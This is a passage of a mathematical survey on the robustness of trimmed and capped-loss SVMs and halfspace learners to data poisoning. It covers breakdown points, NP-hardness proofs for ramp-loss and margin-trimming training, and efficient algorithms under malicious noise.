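The proof is mostly counting. The smaller class starts with rn points. The attacker can remove μn of them, by moving them or flipping their labels, and trimming may then delete another μn clean points. This leaves (r − 2μ)n clean points in the class. If this number is at least (ν − μ)n/2, the surviving clean points can form a permitted average without any poisoned points, and so can those of the larger class. The hulls then always contain averages of clean points, so the distance between them cannot exceed the largest distance between such averages. Poisoned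 points can only enlarge the hulls, which brings them closer together.

If too few points of the smaller class survive trimming, that class has no permitted average and the training problem has no solution. Suppose the smaller class is negative and only q of its points remain. With w = 0 and ρ = b, the positive points have no loss, each remaining negative point has a loss of 2b, and the objective is −(ν − μ)b + 2bq/n. When q is below (ν − μ)n/2, the objective decreases without bound as b grows, and the classifier labels everything positive. The attack in the proof uses only flipped labels, with no distant points, and succeeds because trimming then removes clean examples.

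The table applies the count to a training set of 200 points.

| Share of smaller class, r | Trimmed share, μ | Clean points left in smaller class | Largest permitted ν − μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

For balanced classes and μ = 0.1, ν − μ can be as large as 0.6. Doubling the trimmed share μ cuts this limit to a third. Kanamori and colleagues read this as a trade-off between outliers and complexity. The number of support vectors corresponds to the dimension of the model, so someone who expects many outliers should fit a simpler model. A model that has to use many points from each class will run out of trustworthy ones. The last two rows matter for security data, where attacks may be far rarer than normal traffic. When the smaller class makes up 10% of the data, the theorem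 does not cover trimmed shares of 5% or more.

A defender sees only the poisoned data and so does not know r. If the share of bad points is at most μ̄ and the smaller class makes up a share r′ of the poisoned data, then r is at least r′ − μ̄. With r′ = 0.45 and μ̄ = μ = 0.1, r is at least 0.35, so the safe choice is to keep ν − μ below 2(0.35 − 0.2) = 0.3.

### What "exactly μ" means

The claim that the breakdown point is no higher than μ relies on a dataset built for the purpose, whose smaller class has 2μn + 1 points. The attacker flips μn + 1 of them, and trimming can delete the remaining μn. On other datasets, the same counting shows that w stays bounded as long as the replaced share is at most r − (μ + ν)/2. For 200 balanced points with μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, this allows 60 replacements, whereas a limit of μ would allow 20. Without trimming, the same ν allows 70.

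By this measure trimming makes the SVM slightly weaker, which is absurd given that one point at x = −59 reduced the untrimmed classifier to w = 0. The measure misses this failure because zero is a bounded value. Trimming helps by stopping poisoned points from dragging the hulls together. If at most μn points are poisoned, the solver is allowed to delete all of them, so the hulls at the global optimum are at least as far apart as the shrunken hulls of the remaining clean points. If those clean hulls do not touch, w cannot be zero.

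This guarantee against collapse requires the global optimum. The bound on the size of w holds even without it, because the counting argument works for every choice of deleted points. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2015), in *Robustification of Learning Algorithms using Hinge-loss*, proved that any local optimum of their learning method with outlier switches has the robustness property they define through the breakdown point. Boundedness therefore doesn't depend on finding the global optimum of their method, but a bounded local optimum can still be a bad classifier, as w = −0.05 is in the eleven-point example.

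### The offset and the kernel

The offset b needs a separate argument. If the kernel and ‖w‖ are both bounded, then w·x is bounded at every point, including the poisoned ones. A very large b would therefore misclassify every point of one label, and enough of those points remain in the objective to keep b from growing that large. For bounded kernels, Kanamori and colleagues obtain a breakdown point of μ for w and b together under the same inequality as before.

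With a linear kernel, a poisoned point can lie so far out that w·x outweighs any b, and it can then pull b the wrong way. In this case, the proof of the full breakdown point also requires ν − μ to be above 2μ. Training works on (ν − μ)n scores, so this condition means poisoned points would make up less than half of them even if none were trimmed, which is the same majority rule as for the median. For balanced classes and μ = 0.1, ν − μ has to lie between 0.2 and 0.6. If a defender with 200 points sets ν − μ to 0.1 instead, the proof covers only 9 replacements rather than 20. The 9 is a lower limit on how many the SVM can withstand, and Kanamori and colleagues leave open whether unbounded kernels do just as well as bounded ones.

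### The spiral experiment

Kanamori and colleagues checked the inequality on 200 points that form two intertwined spirals, one for each class. They replaced μn of the positive points with randomly generated outliers, gave the SVM the true value of μ, and recorded ‖w‖, |b| and the test error. They did this 30 times for each pair (ν, μ) and kept the largest value of each measure.

Once ν − μ exceeded 2(r − 2μ), the norms became large and the test error approached 0.5, which is no better than guessing. For the linear kernel, the test error is uninformative because a straight line cannot separate spirals and the error is about 0.5 even on clean data, but the norms still followed the predicted pattern.

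Random outliers are a mild test of a worst-case theorem, because the largest of 30 draws may be far below what an attacker could achieve. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the failures beyond the limit than for the guarantee within it, since a deliberate attack should also cause trouble where random outliers already do. The experiment also used a local solver, which repeatedly drops the worst-fitting points and solves a convex problem. The good results inside the limit show that local solutions can suffice on this dataset, though the original theorem does not guarantee this. The same paper's accuracy tests with flipped labels compare the trimmed SVM directly with a ramp-loss SVM.

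### Measuring direction instead of size

Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, argue that bounded weights are the wrong criterion for a classifier's robustness. Multiplying w and b by a thousand changes no prediction, and a small w can still point the wrong way. They prove that a regularised linear classifier with an unbounded loss, such as the hinge loss, never breaks down in the usual sense of its weights growing without bound. In their simulation with 100 points per class, one outlier at a distance of about 240 raised the SVM's error to 44.5% while its weights stayed bounded. Dong and Guo (2020), in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*, also find a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible, for a method with an unbounded loss.

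Zhao and colleagues instead use the angular breakdown point, the smallest share of points that must be replaced to turn w by at least 90 degrees from the correct direction. For a linear classifier with an unbounded loss it is 1/n, so one point is enough. For a capped loss, they prove that an attacker must replace at least about nδ/(4 × cap) points. Here δ is the lowest objective value on clean data among classifiers turned by 90 degrees or more, minus the lowest value among the rest, where the objective averages the losses over the n points.

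Ten clean points at yx = 1 with C = 1 and b = 0 give δ = 0.95. For a classifier with a cap of 1, the formula gives a lower bound of three on the replacements needed to turn it, and a direct calculation shows that the attacker needs five. With a cap of 2, the bound falls to two and the true number to four. A lower cap is not always better, because it may also shrink δ. For kernel SVMs, Zhao and colleagues find that a bounded kernel can provide robustness even with an unbounded loss, which agrees with the Ck limit for the hinge loss.

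This result is closer to what a defender of a ramp-loss SVM wants, but it too covers only global minimisers. Zhao and colleagues call the breakdown point of local minimisers unclear, and the bad local minimum in the eleven-point example rules out a general guarantee for local minimisers. The ninety-degree threshold is also a weak test. It ignores b and would miss the backdoor described earlier, which turns w by less than six degrees.

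### Later results

Newer work studies how much damage contamination does, rather than whether it can make an estimate infinite. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) argues that the standard breakdown point guarantees nothing about prediction, and defines a version based on the expected loss. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) studies the smallest contamination that moves an estimate by a chosen amount. This measure suits security better, since a spammer may be satisfied with a few extra percentage points of error.

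*Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, 2026) bounds the estimation error in regression when an adversary alters part of the sample. It also proves that the estimator is qualitatively robust if and only if it trims the largest losses. Unlike Hable and Christmann's result for SVMs, this one does not require a bounded kernel, and it allows unbounded features and parameters.

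Trimming, like capping, offers less protection when the model is flexible enough to fit the bad points along with the good ones. Okuno and Yagishita (2023) observed this in neural networks in *Outlier-robust neural network training*. They added a penalty on how sharply the network's output varies and proved that this variation stays finite when up to n − h of the n training points are bad, where h is the number that training keeps. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) reports that a different family of losses tolerates up to 50% contamination for a broad class of contaminating distributions. Both guarantees concern regression, and neither bounds how many inputs a poisoned classifier would get wrong.

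## Proofs that the best solution is hard to compute

The guarantees for capped and trimmed SVMs depend on how close the solver comes to the global minimum, so the optimality gap d must be small. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can keep d small for every dataset.

### The fewest training errors

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, though good approximations may still be possible. An approximation scheme takes any tolerance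 ε and finds a solution within a factor of 1 − ε of the best (1 + ε when minimising), in time polynomial in the input size for each fixed ε. In a fully polynomial scheme, the running time is also polynomial in 1/ε, which keeps high precision practical.

In the 1990s Chen and Mangasarian showed that deciding whether some linear classifier makes at most a given number of training errors is NP-complete, so finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, credit an earlier proof, from 1978, to Johnson and Preparata, and Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, traces the problem back to Karp's paper on NP-complete problems. But if a linear classifier with no training errors exists, linear programming finds one in polynomial time.

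*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents Angluin and Laird's proof that minimising training errors is hard even for a simpler kind of classifier, one that labels an example positive when every feature on a chosen list equals 1. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, and which is NP-hard. It converts the network into a training set on which the smallest possible number of errors equals the size of the smallest cover. The same training set does not prove hardness for linear classifiers, because its positive examples contain one more 1 than its negative ones, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly by counting the 1s.

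A different encoding works for linear classifiers with b = 0. Each of the network's n points gets its own feature. Point i becomes a training example with a 1 in feature i and the label +1, and a link between i and j becomes an example with a 1 in both features and the label −1. The classifier gets point i right only if wᵢ > 0, and the link right only if wᵢ + wⱼ < 0, so every link forces an error on itself or on one of its endpoints. Taking all the misclassified points, plus one endpoint of each misclassified link, gives a cover no larger than the number of errors. Conversely, setting wᵢ to −2 for the points in any cover and to 1 for the others gives a classifier that errs only on the points in the cover. The proof extends to classifiers with an offset b if we add n copies of the origin with the label −1. A classifier with b ≥ 0 gets all n copies wrong, and the same argument as before works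 for negative b.

### From counting errors to the ramp loss

With s = 0, the ramp loss is 1 for every example with a margin score of 0 or less, and it is never negative for the rest. If examples exactly on the boundary count as errors, a classifier's summed ramp loss is therefore at least its number of errors. Multiplying w and b by a large enough factor makes the sum equal to the number of errors, because every correctly classified example then has a score of at least 1 and a loss of 0. This scaling doesn't change any predictions.

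Let E be the fewest errors that any linear classifier makes, and let w₀ be the weights of such a classifier after this scaling. This classifier's ramp objective is ½‖w₀‖² + CE, while a classifier with more errors has an objective of at least C(E + 1). If C is larger than ½‖w₀‖², the global minimiser therefore makes exactly E errors. Finding it is at least as hard as minimising errors, so ramp-loss training is NP-hard.

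In the network example, the weights −2 and 1 give every correctly classified example a score of at least 1, and ½‖w₀‖² is at most 2n, so with C = 2n + 1, dividing the minimum of the ramp objective by C and rounding down gives the size of the smallest cover. A small C does not avoid the problem, because repeating every training example r times has the same effect as multiplying C by r.

With a cap of 2, the ramp minimiser may make more than E errors, since an example on the boundary has half the loss of a badly misclassified one. For large C it still makes at most 2E errors, because each error adds at least 1 to the loss and the rescaled best classifier has a loss of 2 for each of its own errors. But Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, cite a proof by Arora and colleagues that it is hard to come within any constant factor of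 the fewest errors. *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* also proves that approximation within a constant factor is hard. Ramp-loss training is therefore NP-hard for any constant cap.

Computational hardness helped make the hinge loss standard. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* recounts that Cortes and Vapnik's original SVM paper considered a family of penalties with an exponent η, where η = 0 counts errors. Cortes and Vapnik noted that the problem is NP-hard for η below 1 and suggested η = 1, which is the hinge loss.

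Capping can make optimisation hard outside SVMs too. *Minimizing Sum of Truncated Convex Functions and Its Applications* (Liu and Jiang, 2016) and *Minimizing a Sum of Clipped Convex Functions* (2019) prove that minimising a sum of capped convex functions is NP-hard in general. Those proofs alone do not show that minimising the ramp loss is hard, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy.

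### Discarding points for the widest margin

Trimming fixes the number of points to drop instead of setting a penalty for each bad point, but the solver still has to choose which points to drop. In *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2021) study this choice when an attacker can poison at most z of n points. The defender discards z points so that the rest have the widest possible margin, with no point violating it. Ding and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete even for a one-class SVM, which separates a single set of points from the origin. Its margin is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the remaining points.

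The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has l variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "u₁ or not u₂ or u₃". The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

Ding and colleagues turn the formula into points in l + 1 dimensions. Variable i becomes a pair of unit vectors, eᵢ for true and −eᵢ for false, and there is one more such pair along an extra axis. Each clause becomes one point. Its coordinate on axis i is α if the clause contains variable i unnegated, −α if it contains the variable negated, and 0 otherwise, where α is a constant above ½. Its coordinate on the extra axis is 3α. The solver may discard l + 1 points.

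No margin is possible while both vectors of a pair remain, because the origin lies halfway between them. There are l + 1 pairs and the solver can discard l + 1 points, so it has to drop one vector from each pair and keep all the clause points. Its choices therefore assign true or false to each variable. The mean of the remaining unit vectors is 1/√(l + 1) from the origin, so the margin cannot be wider than that.

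Whether the margin reaches this width depends on the clause points. Suppose the solver keeps the positive vector on the extra axis. A clause point with at least one true term then lies at a distance of at least (3α + α − 2α)/√(l + 1) = 2α/√(l + 1), measured in the direction of the mean. This exceeds 1/√(l + 1), so the point does not narrow the margin. If all three terms are false, the distance is (3α − 3α)/√(l + 1) = 0, and the point brings the hull closer to the origin. Keeping the negative vector on the extra axis never helps, because every clause point then has a distance of 0 or less. The full width is therefore possible only if some assignment makes every clause true.

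For example, with α = 1 the clause "u₁ or not u₂ or u₃" becomes the point (1, −1, 1, 3). If all three variables are true, the direction is (½, ½, ½, ½) and the clause point is at a distance of 2, beyond the margin of ½. If u₁ and u₃ are false and u₂ is true, the direction is (−½, ½, −½, ½) and the distance is 0.

The proof's implications for approximation depend on how much a false clause narrows the margin. By the geometry of a right-angled triangle, one false clause reduces the margin to at most 1/√(1 + 1/(12α²(l + 1))) times its full width. The table gives this bound for α = 1.

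| Variables, l | Widest margin if the formula is satisfiable | Upper limit if it is not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5000 | 0.4949 | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.3162 | 0.3149 | 0.4% |
| 99 | 0.1000 | 0.09996 | 0.04% |
| 999 | 0.03162 | 0.03162 | 0.004% |

The relative difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(l + 1). With a fully polynomial scheme, one could set ε below this difference and still finish in time polynomial in l, which would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Ding and colleagues therefore conclude that no such scheme exists unless P = NP. In a remark, they also rule out a polynomial-time (1 − ε)-approximation "for any given ε", but their proof does not support this. An algorithm that always reached 99% of the widest margin would serve a defender almost as well as an exact one. The theorem does not exclude such an algorithm, because it could not distinguish the two cases once l is 4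 or more.

Ding and colleagues cite a stronger result for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. When the data contain outliers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best solution to within a constant factor if the exponential time hypothesis holds, meaning that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For SVMs, they knew of no earlier result on the hardness of approximation. They proved their own result for the hard margin because they expected the soft margin to be at least as hard. A trimmed hinge-loss SVM inherits the NP-hardness, since a large enough C makes it avoid all violations whenever that is possible. After the proof, they turned to removing outliers before training, which they also tested against attacks.

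### Learning when an attacker chooses the labels

Much stronger limits on approximation come from learning theory, where a linear classifier is usually called a halfspace. Agnostic learning means finding a classifier nearly as accurate as the best halfspace, without assuming anything about the labels. This covers label-flip poisoning, since a training set on which some halfspace is 99% accurate could be separable data in which an attacker has flipped 1% of the labels.

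Giving every example the more common label is right at least half the time, and it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that does noticeably better. For any positive constants ε and δ, this hardness holds for finding a halfspace that classifies a fraction ½ + δ of the examples correctly, even if another halfspace classifies a fraction 1 − ε correctly. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved this for binary features in 2006, and Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues independently proved it for real-valued features the same year. The best earlier result, by Bshouty and Burroughs, had only ruled out getting within a factor of about 84/85 of the best accuracy.

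Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues began with systems of linear equations. They proved that even if some solution satisfies almost all the equations, it is hard to find one that satisfies more than a tiny share. They then turned each equation a·w = c into two inequalities, a·w > c − τ and a·w < c + τ for a small τ, and each inequality into a labelled example. A solution that satisfies the equation classifies both examples correctly, while one that misses it by more than τ classifies exactly one correctly. A solution that misses nearly all the equations therefore classifies about half the examples correctly.

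Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) showed in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that the problem stays NP-hard even when a fraction 1 − ε of the examples fit a very simple rule, one that only checks whether certain binary features have certain values.

Their result limits how small an optimality gap d a polynomial-time solver can guarantee. With D features, such a rule can be written as a linear classifier whose weights are 0, 2 or −2 and whose correctly classified examples all score at least 1. Its ramp objective with a cap of 1 is at most 2D + Cεn on n examples. A solver that guaranteed a gap below C(½ − 2ε)n − 2D would find a halfspace that correctly classifies more than ½ + ε of the examples, which is NP-hard. When n is large compared with D/C, a polynomial-time solver therefore cannot guarantee a gap much below Cn/2. A classifier that ignores the features already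 has a gap of at most Cn/2, since its objective is at most Cn/2. By comparison, poisoned points that make up 3% of the data add at most 0.03Cn to the objective, because the loss on each point is capped at 1.

Changing the type of classifier does not obviously make the problem easier. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that it remains NP-hard if the learner may return a polynomial classifier of any constant degree, as an SVM with a polynomial kernel does. They also cite work by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao suggesting that current techniques are unlikely to prove hardness for every type of classifier assuming only P ≠ NP. Proofs that cover every type rest on stronger assumptions.

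Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues gave one such proof, assuming that the Ajtai–Dwork encryption system is secure, but it applies only when the share of wrong labels is close to one half. Daniely covered small shares of wrong labels with an assumption about random logical formulas in which each constraint fixes whether an odd or even number of K chosen terms is true. The best assignment for such a random formula satisfies only about half the constraints, and Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these formulas from ones in which nearly all constraints can hold together. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error rate below ½ − 1/nᶜ for any constant c > 0, where n here is the number of features, even if the best halfspace has an error rate below any chosen positive constant.

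Daniely's result also holds when the best halfspace classifies most examples with a large margin, so the problem stays hard for methods that favour wide margins, such as the SVM. Daniely proved a similar limit, without unproven assumptions, for algorithms that use only averages over the data. These include gradient methods, according to *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026).

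Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached nearly the same conclusion from an assumption more familiar to cryptographers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can approximate the shortest vectors of every lattice within a polynomial factor. This requires only the worst instances to be hard, whereas Daniely's assumption requires random instances to be hard.

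In Tiegel's construction, the examples lie in thin layers perpendicular to a secret direction, alternating between positive and negative. An efficient algorithm that does not know the direction cannot distinguish them from a Gaussian cloud with random labels. A polynomial can separate the layers, and treating each of its terms as a feature turns it into a halfspace.

Matching the best halfspace remains hard even when the features are Gaussian. Under the same lattice assumption, Tiegel shows that getting within ε of its error rate takes time of roughly D to the power 1/ε², up to small corrections in the exponent. For ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves near-optimal hardness for boundaries through the origin, so fixing b at 0 does not help much. The proof assumes that learning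 with errors, a lattice-related problem about noisy linear equations, takes nearly exponential time. Weaker error guarantees are computationally feasible on such data, as *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) shows for a broad family of distributions.

### Real datasets and the number of features

These results mean that every fast algorithm fails on some datasets, but the datasets in the proofs encode networks, formulas or secret directions, and spam and network traffic may not resemble them. The proofs also construct the whole training set, whereas a poisoning attacker usually controls a small part of it, so they do not show that adding a few points to ordinary data makes the best classifier hard to find. But solvers have also had difficulty with real data, and *Support Vector Machines with the Hard-Margin Loss* (2022) describes optimal training with non-convex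 losses as limited to a few hundred examples.

The hard datasets also need many features. The vertex cover encoding uses one feature per network point, and Ding and colleagues use one per variable plus one. If the number of features D is fixed, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of examples n, because the number of ways a flat boundary can split the points grows only polynomially with n. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, quote Cover's formula for the largest possible number of splits, 2 Σ C(n − 1, j) with j running from 0 to D, where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n − 1. For 150 points, that gives about 1.1 million splits with three features and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with ten, compared with 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible labellings. He and Little's algorithm finds the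 boundary with the fewest errors in time at most proportional to n to the power D + 1. For 150 points and three features, they put its worst case at 1.2 seconds.

A similar enumeration works for the ramp loss. Liu and Jiang divide the space of solutions into pieces by which examples have losses at the cap. For each piece, the solver drops the capped examples, solves the remaining convex problem, and adds the cap for each one dropped. The lowest total is the global minimum. The solver can ignore the borders between pieces because dropping the wrong examples can only make the total too high. In the eleven-point example with s = 0, the two pieces are w > 0 and w < 0, and each contains one of the two local minima. For 150 points with three features and an offset, there are at most about 1.1 million pieces with a cap of 1, and about 21 million with a cap of 2. *On the exact minimization of saturated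 loss functions for robust regression* (2018) proves a similar polynomial bound for capped losses in regression.

Kernels can remove this advantage even when the original data have few features, because the advantage depends on the dimension of the space into which the kernel maps the data. An RBF kernel can produce every labelling of n distinct points, so there are still 2ⁿ splits to consider. The NP-hardness proof based on counting errors also does not apply to this kernel, because it can always classify distinct points with zero errors.

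## Proofs that robust learning can be efficient under assumptions

The hardness proofs allow the entire training set to be worst-case. But a defender may know, for example, that the genuine data form a single rounded cloud or that a wide gap separates the classes. Several polynomial-time methods use such knowledge to learn despite bad examples. An attacker who only adds points cannot falsify an assumption about the clean examples, but may easily falsify one about the whole training set.

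### Flipped labels on well-behaved data

*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* proves that gradient descent on a capped loss can succeed when an attacker flips labels but leaves the features alone. With b = 0 and w kept at length 1, the loss at margin score m is

1/(1 + e^(m/σ)).

This loss falls smoothly from 1 for badly misclassified points to 0 for well-classified ones, and σ sets the width of the drop. Like the ramp loss, it is bounded and non-convex.

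The proof assumes that the features have mean zero, are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The density of every two-dimensional projection must also be at least 1/U within a distance R of the centre, never exceed U, and fall fast enough further away. Gaussian data qualify, as do all log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm) and some with heavy tails. The method's error rate is at most a constant times opt, plus ε, where opt is the error rate of the best halfspace on the noisy labels. Achieving this takes about D/ε⁴ examples for D features, up to logarithmic factors, and a number of gradient computations proportional to the number of examples.

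The bad local minima vanish because nearly all the pull on w comes from points whose scores are within a few σ of zero, which lie in a thin strip along the current boundary. Suppose this boundary makes an angle θ with the best one, which it crosses at the centre of the data. Away from the crossing, the best classifier labels one half of the strip positive and the other half negative. The points there all rotate w towards the best classifier, and the lower limit on the density guarantees that there are enough of them. Points near the crossing can pull the wrong way, but their total pull is at most of order (σ/sin θ)². Wrong labels add at most of order √(opt/σ) to this. If σ is a large enough multiple of opt, and θ a large enough multiple of σ, the correct pull is larger and gradient descent cannot stop at this boundary.

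Stopping points can therefore exist only near the best direction or its exact opposite. A classifier pointing in the opposite direction gets almost everything wrong, so a check on labelled data will detect it, and reversing the sign of w corrects it. The bad minimum in the eleven-point example, at w = −0.05, is of this kind. The classifier there gets ten of the eleven training points wrong, and reversing the sign leaves one error.

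The assumption covers every feature vector in the training set, including those with wrong labels, so an attacker who can choose features can break it. A point on the current boundary at distance r from the centre has a pull of r/(4σ), which grows without limit as r increases. As w rotates past such a point, its loss jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 within an angle of about σ/r. If r is large enough, even a small share of these points makes the objective rise more steeply than the clean data make it fall, which creates a new local minimum.

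The constants in the proof are also very large. Its upper bound on the angle between the learned classifier and the best one is at least 580,000 times opt, so it rules out a classifier at right angles to the best one only if fewer than about three labels in a million are wrong. The theorem shows how the error scales with the noise, but it doesn't give a usable error bound for a real filter.

The same work proves that no convex loss achieves this scaling. For Gaussian features, it constructs one pattern of flipped labels, all on points far from the centre. Under this pattern, minimising any convex loss that does not increase with the margin score gives an error of at least order opt × √log(1/opt). The factor multiplying opt can grow to log(1/opt) for log-concave data and to a power of 1/opt for heavy tails. Ignoring constants, with 1% wrong labels the factor is about 2 for Gaussian data, and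 4.6 for log-concave data or for tails whose density falls with the fifth power of distance. With 0.01% wrong labels, the three factors are about 3, 9 and 22. The non-convex loss therefore gains little on Gaussian data and more where points far from the centre are common, which fits the earlier account of leverage.

### Attackers who also choose the features

Under malicious noise, each training example has probability p of being made up by an attacker, who chooses both its features and its label. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the examples it has already received. Kearns and Li showed in 1988 that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε for every distribution once p exceeds ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, this limit is about 4.8%.

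*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches this limit up to a constant factor, if b = 0 and the clean features are log-concave with mean zero, no correlations and variance 1. The algorithm starts with a rough classifier and improves it in rounds. Each round keeps only the training points in a band around the current boundary, and the band gets narrower from one round to the next. A linear program then gives each point a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted points do not vary more than clean data would in directions close to the current w. The algorithm then minimises the weighted hinge loss, rescaled to the width of the band, among classifiers close to the current one. Each round cuts the error rate by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε).

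Narrowing the search helps because classifiers close to the current one disagree mainly inside the band, so the learner can ignore the rest of the data. The table gives the noise rates that Awasthi and colleagues derive for three versions of the method. The last column is calculated with all constants and logarithmic factors set to 1.

| Method | Tolerated noise rate, up to constants | For ε = 0.05 and D = 10,000 |
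|---|---|---|
| One hinge-loss minimisation | ε²/√D | 0.0025% |
| Hinge loss in shrinking bands | ε/√D | 0.05% |
| Shrinking bands, variance analysis and weights | ε | 5% |

Without the weights, an attacker can defeat the algorithm with mislabelled examples that lie close to the true boundary but very far from the centre. Their hinge loss can outweigh that of all the clean examples in the band, as the point at x = 20 did in the eleven-point example.

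Like the cap on a bounded loss, the weights limit the influence of individual points, but the linear program sets them according to the spread of the features rather than how well the classifier fits each point. Every optimisation problem that follows is convex. The assumption concerns only the clean data, so poisoning cannot break it, but the clean data may not satisfy it to begin with. For example, a log-concave density has a single peak, so the theorem does not cover features that form several separate clusters.

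### Constant noise rates for data with a margin

In these results, the attacker's share p has to shrink with the target error ε. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, removes this requirement by making stronger assumptions about the clean data, which must come from a mixture of at most 64 log-concave clusters, with every point at least a distance γ from the true boundary. Long and Servedio had shown that, with no assumption about the distribution, minimising a convex loss tolerates a noise rate of at most order εγ. Talwar proved in 2020 that the ordinary SVM tolerates a rate of order γ under both assumptions.

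Shen's algorithm keeps the hinge loss. It computes weights for the examples once, so that the weighted variance of the data is small in every direction, and then minimises the weighted hinge loss to find the classifier's parameter vector w. Suppose the resulting classifier gets a clean example wrong. The cluster assumption ensures that many other clean examples have nearly the same score, so they violate the margin too. Each of these examples pulls w towards the true direction with a strength of at least γ times its weight. The limit on the variance keeps the total pull of the poisoned points below the combined pull of these clean examples, so the pulls cannot cancel and w cannot minimise the weighted loss.

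Here too the assumptions concern only clean data, but they are severe. The theorem allows a noise rate of at most 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion. For ε = 0.1, the margin must be about 48 times the largest standard deviation allowed for a cluster in any direction. With 1,000 features and a 10% chance of failure, the stated sample size exceeds four trillion. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, but also says that this approach cannot come close to tolerating a noise rate of one half. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the result to classifiers that use only a few of the features, for which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of D.

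*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) traces the small noise rate to the variance test. An attacker can hide poisoned points where some clean points already lie. Suppose 1% of the data are poisoned and lie ten standard deviations from the centre, among a small group of clean points. They contribute 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, no more than the clean data do, so they pass the test. Their average pull is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, ten times what the same number of points would exert at one standard deviation. In general, if a fraction p of the data is poisoned, the pull that can pass the test is of order √p.

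A test of the fourth powers of the distances catches these points, because 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100. Li proves that testing powers up to 2t reduces the remaining pull to order p^(1 − 1/(2t)), with a constant that grows with t. For p = 1%, this expression without the constant is 0.10 for the variance, 0.032 for fourth powers and 0.022 for sixth powers. The running time grows as n to a power proportional to t, so greater robustness requires more computation, and no choice of t brings the tolerated rate near one half. Li's barriers apply to methods that test the data using such averages, and a different kind of algorithm might avoid them.

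Li also proves that, even on log-concave clusters with a margin, there are cases in which no learner can get its error rate below p/(2(1 − p)), which is 5.6% for p = 10%. With a strict margin, these cases need at least about 1/p clusters. Shen's theorem does not cover them, because its other conditions guarantee that each clean example has many others with a similar score.

### Learning with a clean reference sample

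A stronger attacker can inspect the clean training set and replace a share p of it with anything. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case that works for a wide range of known feature distributions, including all log-concave ones. The algorithm looks for low-degree polynomials whose average over the training data is much larger than the clean distribution allows, and removes the points responsible. It then fits a polynomial to the labels and uses it to classify. Without the filter, a single point far enough from the rest could make even the best polynomial's error arbitrarily large.

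The resulting error rate is at most 2p + ε. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the earlier bound for replaced points. In general, no deterministic classifier can do better.

A classifier that makes some of its decisions at random can reach an error of p + ε. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm for this, building on a slower one by Blanc. For each candidate for the true classifier, the algorithm estimates the share of the data that the attacker would have had to replace to produce the training set. It then looks for a random mixture of classifiers whose error against each candidate is at most that candidate's share plus ε. For the true classifier, the share is at most p, so the mixture's error against it is at most p + ε.

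For a halfspace on Gaussian data, the running time is about D to the power 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in D for any fixed ε, but it grows with 1/ε about as steeply as Tiegel's lower bound for the related problem of matching the best halfspace under label noise.

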